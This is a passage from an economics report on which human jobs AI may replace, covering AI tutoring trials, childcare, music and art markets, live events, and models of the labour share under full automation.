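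Both university trials kept the instructor, but they suggest that AI replaced some of the help students would otherwise have asked a person for. Maryland students who used the assistant were more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. In the larger trial, about a quarter of the instructors who used AI noticed changes in how students sought human help, and one had fewer emails and office-hour visits. Universities could respond by hiring fewer teaching assistants, though neither trial measured this.

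The gains in Tennessee were about what pupils would get from practising on Khan Academy without AI, so Khanmigo may have contributed little.

### Whether students use AI tutors when nobody makes them

Nearly all the Tennessee pupils tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. These pupils had set times for practice and a teacher in the room, which should have made them more likely to use the tutor than pupils working alone at home.

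Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 355 pupils in two school districts. Of the pupils assigned to use the tutor alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use in the two districts was 2 and 5 minutes a week, although the provider recommended 30. Other pupils worked in small groups with a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The helpers raised average use by only 1 and 4 minutes a week, and reading scores did not improve.

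These figures are typical of educational software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such tools as much as their makers recommend. Use was somewhat higher for Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona. Half solved at least two problems a week, perhaps because teachers assigned the problems and pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

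Adults who choose to study also tend to drop out. In 2019, Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* that about 3% of people who signed up for Harvard and MIT's free online courses in 2017–18 finished them. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% finished. Many of the others only wanted to look around, and people who pay are more committed to begin with, so the gap does not show how much paying helped.

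These results may show that students need a person, or only that the software was badly designed. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, compares Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Most pupils would ignore a human tutor who did that too. Khan Academy has since rebuilt its classroom version so that Khanmigo takes part in pupils' practice.

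It is too early to tell whether the new version will work. Khan Academy had already made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, and pupils did not send noticeably more messages. A stricter design looks more promising. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), some pupils had to get three answers right in a row before moving on, with AI help built into the exercise. They did slightly better on similar problems in a later test without AI, though the gain was only marginally significant.

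Better software might therefore solve much of the problem of low use. But pupils can still close the laptop, and an adult usually has to make them continue. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, told Education Week (2026) that a lasting relationship with a tutor can increase motivation, but that personalised learning can also succeed without one. Nobody has yet run a long trial comparing human and AI tutors for unmotivated pupils.

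### Tools that help a human tutor

Human tutoring programmes raise scores by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year. The Khan Academy programme in Tennessee cost about $15. If a human tutor costs $3,000, a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation costs about $1,000 with the tutor and roughly $20 with the software. But a family can't get the tutor's larger gain by buying more of the software, so parents who can afford a tutor may still have a good reason to hire one.

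AI could also make human tutors better. Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, suggests what a tutor might say next during an online chat with a pupil. In a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by 4 percentage points, with larger gains among pupils of less experienced tutors. If tools like this let beginners teach nearly as well as experts, more people could work as tutors, but experts might find it harder to charge more than beginners.

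A British trial went further by having the AI write the messages, which human tutors checked and sometimes edited before students saw them. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, it involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 on the maths platform Eedi. Students who worked with the AI were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem on the next topic than those who had a human tutor alone. The Mr Barton Maths Podcast reports that the AI was weaker at reading social cues and kept asking questions when students had understood and wanted to move on, though better models could probably fix this.

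Reviewers found no safety problems in more than 3,000 of the AI's conversations. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean many incidents in a national programme. Schools therefore have reason to keep a human checking the messages for now, though one person could eventually monitor many conversations.

These tools can also reduce the number of tutors a school needs. If a tutor teaches one group while another practises on a computer, and the groups swap the next day, the tutor can take twice as many pupils. Demand might grow enough to keep all the tutors employed, because most pupils who would benefit from a tutor don't have one.

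Teachers can also rely on AI too much. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Turkey in which secondary school teachers given an AI assistant mainly used it to produce teaching materials, which they barely edited. Their pupils became less motivated. Nobody had told the pupils about the AI, so the effect probably came from changes in the teaching. In the experiments with stories and pictures, by contrast, people reacted to an AI label.

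### What happened when schools went remote

When the pandemic closed classrooms, human teachers usually continued to teach pupils by video. In the Netherlands, Per Engzell and co-authors studied about 350,000 primary school pupils whose schools closed for eight weeks in 2020. Test scores fell by about 3 percentile points, equivalent to a fifth of a year's learning, so the average pupil seems to have learned little or nothing at home. Losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education.

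Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and co-authors analysed test results from 2.1 million pupils in the United States. They found that pupils in high-poverty schools that stayed remote for most of the 2020–21 school year lost about half a year's progress in maths. Pupils whose schools had reopened also fell behind, but by less.

The extra loss had causes besides the lack of an adult in the room. Teachers had to learn to teach online within days, some children had no quiet place to work, and families were dealing with illness, lost jobs and isolation. Areas that kept schools closed longer also differed from the others in politics and infection rates. Still, the results suggest that explanation alone isn't enough for most children. They don't show that the adult in the room has to be a trained teacher, or that pupils would learn less from AI in an ordinary classroom.

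### What adults do in schools built around AI

A few private schools use software in place of traditional lessons in core subjects. At Alpha School, which began in Austin, Texas, children study these subjects with adaptive software for about two hours a day. Instead of giving traditional lessons, the adults, whom the school calls guides, keep pupils motivated, help them set goals and run afternoon workshops on subjects such as public speaking. Alpha reports very high test scores, but it charged about $40,000 a year in Austin in 2025. Children from families who can pay that much often do well anyway, so it's unclear from the scores how much the software helped.

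David Game College in London started a class in 2024 in which about 20 teenagers prepared for their GCSE exams with AI instead of subject teachers. It employed three "learning coaches" to support them, watch their behaviour and teach things the AI was bad at, including art and sex education. The college did not save on staff, since the class had one adult for about seven pupils, compared with one teacher for about 17 in English state secondary schools.

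Parents at these schools pay for small groups. Cheaper schools might instead use AI to let one supervisor look after 30 pupils without needing to know any chemistry. The number of adults in schools might then stay steady while their pay fell, because more people could do the job.

### Childcare

Childcare workers spend most of their time watching, feeding, changing, comforting and playing with children. Software can fill in attendance records or send parents photographs, but this is a small part of the job. No robot in general use can change a nappy or stop one toddler from biting another. Better robots may eventually remove that limit, as in elder care, but children's need for affection is more likely to last.

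The strongest evidence on what young children need comes from Romanian orphanages, where each carer looked after many children. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 children aged 6 to 31 months either to move to foster care or to stay in an institution. At four and a half, the children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay. The trial shows how badly children can do without enough attention from a carer, but it didn't test whether a machine could provide some of that attention.

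Experiments on language learning come closer to that question. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 2003 that nine-month-old American babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after 12 play sessions with a Mandarin speaker. Babies who watched recordings of the same speakers showed no measurable learning. But in a 2014 experiment by Sarah Roseberry and colleagues, two-year-olds learned new words from a live video call about as well as from someone in the room, and did not learn them from a recording. Toddlers may therefore need someone who responds to them more than they need someone in the room. AI can respond too, so it might be able to teach a child words, but these experiments don't show whether a child could form a secure attachment to it.

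Parents and voters may not want AI to replace childcare workers, even if it could. Childcare was one of the few occupations that Americans in Friis and Riley's survey wanted to keep off-limits to AI however good it became. The law also protects these jobs, since many US states require at least one adult for every four babies in a nursery. But because such rules limit how many children each worker can look after, nurseries' costs rise with wages, a problem known as Baumol's cost disease. Parents whose pay doesn't keep up with carers' wages may have to work less and look after their children themselves, which for now is far more likely than AI to take work away from nursery staff.

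## What AI can and cannot replace in music, art and performance

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, used live music as an extreme example of work that machines can't speed up. On the next page, he conceded that technology had largely got around the problem, because the mass media offered "close substitutes for live performance" and had raised productivity spectacularly. His horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor to perform, which comes to 18 seconds per listener for an audience of 500 in a hall, but less than a hundredth of a second per listener if a million people hear a recording.

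How easily AI can replace an artist depends on what the artist sells. A songwriter can sell the same tune as a concert, a recording, an advertising jingle or a handwritten score. Concertgoers want to be in the room while people play. Someone who streams the recording may want only the sound, or may want that particular singer. The advertiser wants a tune that suits the product, delivered on time, and the collector who buys the score wants the paper the songwriter wrote on. AI competes most directly for the advertiser and for listeners who want only the sound.

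### How recordings changed musicians' work

Baumol expected rising costs to make theatres shrink, depend on donations or be taken over by amateurs. Coey (2025) generalizes from the concession about mass media. The more expensive a human service becomes, the more an inventor can earn from a good substitute, so the elasticity of substitution between human services and machine-made goods may rise over time. Coey makes an exception for buyers who insist on a human, because no invention can fully satisfy them.

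Live performers found ways to save labor too. Four people with amplifiers can fill a hall with sound, which once took a band of sixteen. *Is Rock 'n' Roll a Symptom of Baumol's Disease?* suggests that rising costs help explain why American popular music moved from big bands to rock 'n' roll in the 1950s.

Recordings also changed who earned the money. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. This happens when listeners won't accept several mediocre singers in place of one great one, and when technology lets a single singer reach everybody. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* gives the example of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Before the phonograph, the best singer in town might be the best that people there ever heard, but afterwards they could listen to Caruso.

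Suppose 100 towns each have one singer and 1,000 listeners, and each listener pays $10 a year for a concert, so every singer earns $10,000. Then the best singer sells a recording for $2, and 70% of listeners buy it instead of going to the concert. The other 30% spend enough to employ 30 singers at the old pay. The last column shows what happens if each person who switched buys one recording from each of the five best singers.

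| | Before recordings | One recording each | Five recordings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on concerts | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Spending on recordings | $0 | $140,000 | $700,000 |
| Earnings of each recording star | – | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Singers with work | 100 | 31 | 35 |

The star earns 14 times as much as before without being 14 times as good. In the last column, people spend as much on music as they did before recordings, but only about a third as many singers have work.

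Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested Rosen's theory on the arrival of American television. Early stations had to film their shows live and near the transmitter, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. Koenig compared places that got a station with places that didn't have one yet. A station doubled the share of local entertainers whose incomes reached the top 1% of US wages, while the total number of entertainers fell by about 13%. Places that were next in line when regulators froze new licences in 1948 showed no such change, so stations probably didn't just open where entertainment was already changing. The local effect disappeared after videotape arrived in 1956 and removed the need to film locally.

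Television and records still needed human stars, but a generated song doesn't need a performer, so the money that once went to singers like Caruso can go to whoever owns the software or uploads the track. If AI replaces recorded performers as well, even the few winners in Rosen's model could lose income.

### Generated music on streaming services

Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days, they make up more than half of new uploads. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters usually upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams are fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*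 (2026).

If both figures still hold, as few as 15 to 45 of every 10,000 streams come from people actually listening to AI-generated music. Uploads are a poor measure of demand because making and uploading another track costs almost nothing, so uploading thousands can be profitable even if each is expected to earn only a few cents. In July 2026 Deezer announced it would take down AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. Its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, had wondered whether the uploads came from a new musical scene or a change in young people's tastes, but told Michigan Public (2025) that there was no sign of either so far.

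But these figures don't show that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer keeps it out of its recommendations and playlists. The company says this is why the numbers are low. On Spotify, AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams from listeners who weren't told how the music was made, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

Most people can't hear the difference between AI-generated and human music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. Even so, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to offer such a filter before the end of 2026, and the number of people who use it will be better evidence of this preference than the survey. It still won't show what they would pay to avoid AI music,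 since the filter is just a switch in the app.

Human recordings are vulnerable to competition from AI-generated music when listeners just want two hours of quiet piano while they study. A service that pays royalties on human recordings would have a financial reason to play generated music instead. Singers whose fans choose to listen to their new albums are probably safe from this competition, at least for now.

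### Illustrations, stock images and translation

The best evidence on visual art comes from Pixiv, a site with more than 100 million users where artists post pictures in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened there after October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator unusually good at this style. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not draw a character consistently from panel to panel. The researchers therefore used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators.

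Illustrators who were already on the site uploaded 10.1% fewer pictures a month than they would have if they had followed the trend among comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among those who regularly linked to sites where they sold their work. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which matters because artists turn this attention into paid subscriptions and commissions. Uploads and bookmarks fell more for artists who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from Pokémon. This suggests that the artists were losing out to AI pictures, not just discouraged by news about AI.

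Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched to AI. Nearly 90% of the AI pictures came from people who joined after the launch. Among these newcomers, illustrators who mainly used AI uploaded about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Kim and colleagues measured a 10% fall in uploads but could not observe income, which may have changed by a different amount. The true effect on illustrators would be smaller if some artists moved their work to other sites, and larger if comic artists, the comparison group, also lost some of their audience. The data end in March 2023, and newer image generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comics have probably lost much of their protection from AI.

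One large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use, began to accept AI images in December 2022 but banned them for some subjects, such as pictures containing brand names. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, compared the two kinds of subject. Where the marketplace allowed AI, total sales rose by 82%, sales of non-AI images fell by 28% and the number of artists selling non-AI images fell by 29%. A subject that used to sell 100 images a week would now sell about 182, including 72 made without AI.

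The marketplace labelled every AI image, so buyers knew what they were getting. Human-made images cost the same, according to Goldberg and Lam (2025) in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. This is strong evidence that most of these buyers place little value on a human maker. The exact effect sizes are less certain. The earlier paper estimated that total sales rose by only 39%, although it also found that AI images displaced others.

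Human photographers kept more of the market for pictures of people, partly because the marketplace requires a signed legal release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to provide for an AI-generated face. This doesn't necessarily mean that buyers preferred their work.

Artists who work on commission have also lost business. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Hui and colleagues in which freelancers in artistic occupations, including high-quality ones, lost both work and earnings after image generators appeared. The paper also reports a 17% fall in job posts for image creation. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, a graphic designer says a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Of the 11 interviewees in design and media, ten used AI themselves and seven said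 it was replacing human work.

Translation has faced machine competition for longer than illustration has. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found that translator employment was lower where people used Google Translate more. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of US jobs is now almost 20% below its peak. The number of translators kept growing for years after free translation became available and fell only as the software improved. Employment of illustrators might also fall only after a delay, although image generators have improved much faster than early translation software did.

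Wage data look more reassuring. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, from the Association for Cultural Economics International, the economist Christos Makridis finds no collapse in earnings among the American artists whose work overlaps most with what language models can do. The effect on employment is unclear, and working hours changed more than pay. But average earnings can hold steady if the artists who lose their customers leave the occupation. On the stock image marketplace, sales of non-AI images and the number of artists selling them fell by almost the same percentage, so each remaining artist sold about as much as before, on average. Makridis also measured exposure to language models rather than image generators, so the study may miss much of the effect on illustrators.

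### Original works

A collector who buys an original is paying for an object with a particular history, which a copy can't have. This protects artists from imitations of their own work, and the art print experiments suggest that buyers value scarcity more when a human made the print. But collectors may still buy AI art. In 2018 a portrait that a French art collective had generated with AI sold at Christie's for $432,500, more than 40 times the top estimate. The buyer was presumably paying for an early example of AI art, which later works cannot be.

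The market for originals has not grown steadily with wealth either. According to the annual report by Art Basel and the bank UBS, global art sales fell from $68.2 billion in 2014 to $57.5 billion in 2024. After adjusting for US inflation, sales fell by more than a third while the very rich became much richer. Resales make up a large part of this market, and most of what a buyer pays for a resold painting goes to its previous owner.

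### Spending on live events

Concerts might benefit if AI makes recordings less special. Ozimek notes in an Economic Innovation Group essay that bars already pay bands to perform, even though customers could hear far better ones on their phones for almost nothing. But technology can replace part of a live show. Since 2022, London audiences have bought well over a million tickets to *ABBA Voyage*, in which digital versions replace the four singers but a ten-piece band still plays live.

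People are spending more on some live events but not on others. The table combines figures from the trade magazine Pollstar, the Broadway League and Deloitte. The last column adjusts for inflation, using US consumer prices for the first two rows and British consumer prices for the third.

| Ticket revenue | Before the pandemic | Recent | Change | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 biggest concert tours worldwide | $5.5bn (2019) | $9.5bn (2024) | +73% | About +40% |
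| Broadway theatres | $1.83bn (2018–19) | $1.89bn (2024–25) | +3% | About −18% |
| Premier League football matches | £0.68bn (2018–19) | £0.9bn (2023–24) | +32% | About +7% |

American GDP per person grew by roughly a tenth in real terms between 2019 and 2024. Higher incomes alone can't explain the 40% increase in concert revenue, since that would require an income elasticity of nearly four, meaning that spending rose almost 4% for each 1% rise in income. Promoters have also become better at charging what fans will pay, and the biggest stars toured heavily after the pandemic. About a fifth more people bought tickets, and the rest of the increase came from higher prices. Broadway's audience stayed about the same size, at a little under 15 million, but its average ticket price fell relative to other prices.

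Live performance has had difficulty keeping its share of spending over the long run. Baumol and Bowen calculated that Americans spent 15 cents of every $100 of disposable income on tickets to the performing arts in 1929 and 11 cents in 1963, when they were much richer. In surveys by the National Endowment for the Arts, the share of American adults who attended a classical concert fell from 13% in 1982 to 8.6% in 2017. Yet in the household surveys, richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on admissions than poorer ones do. Both findings can hold if growth brings new things to buy. For example, a rich family in 1963 went to the theatre more than a poor one, but both had a television. This supports Trammell's warning against predicting future spending from what the rich buy today.

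Much of the money people spend on live events goes to very few performers. The economist Alan Krueger found that the top 1% of acts took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. A survey he helped run found that the median American musician made about $21,300 from music that year. In Britain, 44% of grassroots music venues lost money in 2024, according to the Music Venue Trust, a charity.

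In sport, employees receive a large share of revenue. Premier League clubs spent about £4 billion of their £6.3 billion revenue (64%) on wages in 2023–24, according to Deloitte, and most of that went to several hundred players. Hubmer's labor share of 66% for arts, entertainment and recreation may therefore be accurate but of little use for estimating how many people could earn a living in those fields.

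### Chess

Chess suggests that audiences can stay interested in human performers after machines surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any human. Yet chess has become more popular. The website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, and the 2024 world championship match between two people had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Few people watch the online tournaments in which programs play each other, although the games are much stronger.

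Computers have helped human chess attract an audience. Broadcasts show a computer's evaluation of each position, so viewers who couldn't find the best move themselves can tell at once when a grandmaster has missed it. But players may not use a computer's help during a game, and organisers disqualify those caught doing so. Fans feel cheated however good the moves were, because they want to see how well a person can play under pressure.

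A service resembles chess if customers would feel cheated on learning that a machine had done the work. This is probably true of sport, dance, circus, stand-up comedy and virtuoso concerts, because much of the pleasure comes from watching someone do something difficult or risky. It may also be true of songs by a singer with devoted fans. It is not true of most stock images, because buyers chose pictures labelled as AI-made at the same price, and it is probably not true of background music or logos. Fiction is harder to classify, because the AI label in Abel and Johnson's experiment lowered readers' ratings but not the amount they offered to pay.

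Chess is a less encouraging example for jobs. Millions of people can watch the same two players online, so prize money supports perhaps a few dozen professionals in comfort, and many others depend on teaching or making videos. Being hard to replace with a machine did not protect chess players from Rosen's superstar effect. Spending on performers who have to be in the room with a small audience, such as wedding bands, supports more work per dollar. But recordings compete with these performers too, and many couples already hire a DJ.

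## Whether human services could keep wages a large share of income

Suppose AI and robots can eventually do everything people can do, at least as well, except be human. Audiences who wanted human musicians and patients who insisted on a human nurse would still need people to do those jobs. Economists disagree about whether the pay for such work could make up a large share of national income.

### Why standard models send the labor share toward zero

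If 100 workers and 100 robots do the same work, and each produces $50,000 a year, workers receive half of all income. If the robots' owners then build 9,800 more, each worker still earns $50,000, but workers as a group receive 1% of all income. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Trammell compares workers to Italians, who together earn less than everyone else in the world combined because there are so many more non-Italians.

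More detailed models reach the same conclusion. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, machines take over all of the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work because computing power has more important uses, such as reducing existential risks (Fortune, 2026). Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them. People could therefore keep many of today's jobs for good and still receive almost none of the economy's income.

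Baumol's mechanism tends to raise labor's share of income, because spending shifts toward whatever machines have not made cheap. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), better machines raise labor's share by lowering the cost of the tasks they already do, but machines also keep taking over more tasks. The second effect eventually outweighs the first, and all income goes to capital. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), where automation is less complete, labor's share settles at about 40% if no new tasks for people appear and about 60% if new tasks offset the automated ones.

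Models in which labor's share of income falls to zero assume that machines can eventually supply everything people want. This assumption doesn't hold for human-intrinsic goods, which people value because a human provides them. So far, the economy also has no products made entirely without labor. Trammell told Patel that labor still accounts for about half of the value of American computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain.

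### How a mild taste for human services could reverse this

Trammell's counterexample is an economy with only two things to buy, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L). A person's well-being is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Because e is about 2.72, e^(−K) shrinks toward zero as K grows. Machine goods can therefore provide up to 10 units of well-being, while human services can provide at most 1. People in this economy could live well without any human services.

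The number of workers per person cannot grow, so L stays at 1 while K rises. The labor share then follows in three steps:

1. One more unit of machine goods adds 10e^(−K) to well-being, and one more unit of human services adds e^(−1), or 0.368.
2. Prices must be proportional to these values, because otherwise buyers could gain by purchasing less of one and more of the other.
3. Spending is quantity times price, so people spend 10Ke^(−K) on machine goods for every 0.368 they spend on human services.

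| K | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human services | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.679 | 3.679 | 0.368 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by over 99%. People then have nearly all the machine goods they can use, so they spend almost everything on each other's services. When K is very low, adding machine goods lowers the labor share, from 11% at K = 0.5 to 9% at K = 1. A falling labor share early in automation would therefore not rule out a later recovery.

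Human services are also a luxury in this example. At the prices when K is 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none. Someone with the average budget spends 52% of it on them, and someone with twice the average budget spends 68%.

All this depends on the ceiling of 10. If the value of one more unit of machine goods fell by exactly half each time the quantity doubled, spending on them and the labor share would both stay constant. If it fell by less than half, the labor share would fall toward zero. The dispute is therefore about how quickly people get enough of what machines can make.

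Trammell thinks standard models underrate the possibility that human services will keep wages a large share of income. Most combine all goods and services into a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into new machines, so machines can't become cheap relative to concerts. Yet robots that build robots could multiply every year while the number of musicians stayed the same. Many models also assume that budget shares don't change as people get richer, which rules out luxuries.

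### Other things that stay scarce

Despite his own example, Trammell expects the labor share to fall toward zero. One reason is that other things besides human work would still be scarce, including natural beaches, historical artifacts, minerals, cleared flight paths for private jets and patented products. Neither these things nor human performance dominates the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than the 1.1% for arts, entertainment and recreation.

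Some machine-made goods could also keep their value because people use them to compete. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but a side that cut back alone would be at a disadvantage. Trammell thinks the share of income spent on such contests could rise or fall. Extra legal work might become useless once both sides have made every good argument, and spending on it would then level off. In a war, the side with the larger arsenal might almost always win, and military spending could then take up an ever larger share of income.

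People may also never get enough of some machine-made goods. The most plausible example is a longer life, which fits Hall and Jones's model, where people spend a larger share of their income on survival as they get richer. If machines develop and make the drugs that extend life, the money spent on them goes to capital rather than wages. Trammell's other examples include philanthropy, because some donors would always see more good to do.

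These possibilities show that scarcity alone doesn't guarantee a high labor share, but Trammell doesn't estimate how much income any of them would absorb. Very little housing spending pays for work, but housing is weak support for his view because richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on it.

### Time as a limit on consumption

Human services usually take up the buyer's time as well as money. Trammell's second formula makes L the fraction of a person's time spent on a human service:

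u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

N is the quality of machine-made experiences. An hour with the human service is worth 1, and an hour with the machine is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If N is 2 and K is 0.5, an hour with the machine is worth 0.79, so people spend all their time on the human service. If K rises to 1, an hour with the machine is worth 1.26, and people spend no time on the human service even if it is free. Trammell applies the same reasoning to appetite, physical stamina and space in the home. For example, someone who eats a human-cooked dinner gives up a machine-cooked one that may taste better.

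The switch is abrupt because the formula gives every hour with a person the same value. But the first hour of human company in a day is probably worth much more than the tenth, so people might keep some human company however good the alternatives became. A commenter on Trammell's Forethought essay also objects that some human experiences have no machine version, because a person's presence defines them.

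The argument applies best to entertainment, where one evening out rules out another, and less well to care. Childcare gives parents more free time, and a hospital patient spends the day in bed whether or not a nurse visits. Buyers can also add a person to a machine-made service without spending extra time, as in Imas's example of a largely automated medical appointment where a doctor delivers the diagnosis. Trammell doubts that people would value very small human contributions, such as a single hand-sewn stitch in a factory-made sweater, but hearing a diagnosis from a doctor seems much more important.

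### New goods

Trammell's most important objection is that inventions will expand what machines can offer. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 arguing that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, while a song would take as much work to sing as ever. They would have predicted that people would eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, the share spent on singers is still close to zero, mostly because people invented things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

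To include new goods, Trammell changes the first formula:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is now the maximum well-being that machine goods can provide, and it rises as people or AI systems invent new goods. The table shows the labor share with L still at 1. A unit of K is a tenth as large as in the earlier table, so the column with N fixed at 10 begins with the same three results.

| K | N stays at 10 | N rises tenfold when K rises a hundredfold | N rises as fast as K |
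|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

If invention is slow, so that N rises much more slowly than K, the labor share falls for a while and then climbs to 89%. Trammell expects invention to keep up, because AI would do the inventing and could design an almost unlimited range of products. He adds that if new ideas become harder to find, research might take a growing share of income. Research spending has already grown from less than 1% of US GDP before 1950 to 3.5% today, and in an automated economy that money would go to capital.

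Productivity growth seems to depend heavily on finding new uses for machines. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that overall productivity in America would have grown about 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if they had kept getting better machines for the tasks they had already automated.

But demand for machines doesn't always keep up with supply. Patel cites research by Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown by a factor of trillions. Trammell jokingly attributes this to people running out of uses for computation so fast that its value halves every 18 months. AI may have changed that. Patel says the H100, a leading AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available.

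Trammell uses soft drinks to explain why companies keep inventing new products. If 7Up had been Coca-Cola's only rival and its makers had kept producing more, people would have tired of it, and Coke's share of spending on soda would have risen. But high prices for Coke would have rewarded anyone who invented another drink that people liked. Companies invented many such drinks, and the original Coke's share fell by more than half. A commenter on the Economic Innovation Group's website makes a similar point about musicians. Even if richer people want more live music, new technology can still take their audience away, as it did in cinemas.

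Trammell likewise interprets the fall in the labor share that Hubmer measured as a sign that people found new uses for capital faster than they tired of the old ones. This is plausible, but Hubmer's data can't confirm it because they follow a fixed set of 362 categories and don't distinguish a new product from a cheaper way of making an old one.

The analogies have limits too. Few people care as much about Coke as about who looks after their children. The Mongolian example is about singers, and spending on singers could stay tiny while spending on doctors and teachers grew. Trammell grants that people may always prefer to watch human footballers and chess players, whatever machines can do.

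### Imas's case for a lasting human sector

Imas argues that some desires have no limit. People can eat only so much, but getting richer doesn't satisfy the wish to have what others lack, because that wish depends on comparison. He finds versions of this idea in Hobbes, Rousseau and the theorist René Girard, who argued that people want things because other people want them. In Imas's experiments, being the only copy added more value to a human-made art print than to an AI-made one. He infers that as people get richer, they will spend more on exclusive things, and that human involvement will make many of those things exclusive.

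He also cites billionaires, who can already afford any machine-made product but still pay for handmade clothes, art by particular artists, and food picked and cooked by hand.

Imas considers performers a misleading example because care, education, hospitality and therapy are far larger fields than the arts. He expects machines to take over paperwork and other routine tasks in these fields, leaving human contact as the main thing customers pay for. Workers could then focus more on that contact and provide a better service.

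Imas predicts that spending and jobs will move toward the relational sector, and that labor's share of income will remain substantial, though not necessarily constant. The size of that share depends on the size of the relational sector. Suppose machines do all the work in other sectors, and human services pay 75% of their revenue to workers, about the figure Hubmer gives for health care. If people spend 30% of their money on human services, the labor share is 22.5%. To keep it at 60%, human services would have to take 80% of all spending. The 75% figure is itself generous, because it includes pay for work at suppliers that machines could take over.

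Recent American data show that jobs can move toward care while the labor share falls. *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), from the partly AI-written website AI, Work and the Economy, reports that health care and social assistance accounted for 107% of net job growth between August 2024 and August 2026, so the rest of the economy lost jobs on balance. It also reports that labor's share of US business output is at its lowest since records began in 1947. These figures don't show whether AI caused either change.

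### Whether today's rich show what everyone will buy later

Trammell and Imas argued about billionaires' spending in the comments on Imas's essay. Trammell pointed out that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages. If the habits of the rich predicted what everyone else would buy as they grew richer, ordinary people would now spend a great deal on human performers, but they spend almost nothing.

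Imas replied that today's billionaires can choose between handmade goods and cheap automated ones, as medieval lords could not, and still pay for human work. He therefore considers the billionaires' choices informative. He also expects some of the new goods people invent to belong to the relational sector.

Trammell was not persuaded that human services could keep wages a large share of income. He thinks rich people in every period buy human services because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would prefer. Today's middle class is richer than the medieval rich were but arguably spends less on human-intrinsic goods. The middle class of the future may likewise spend less on them than today's billionaires do.

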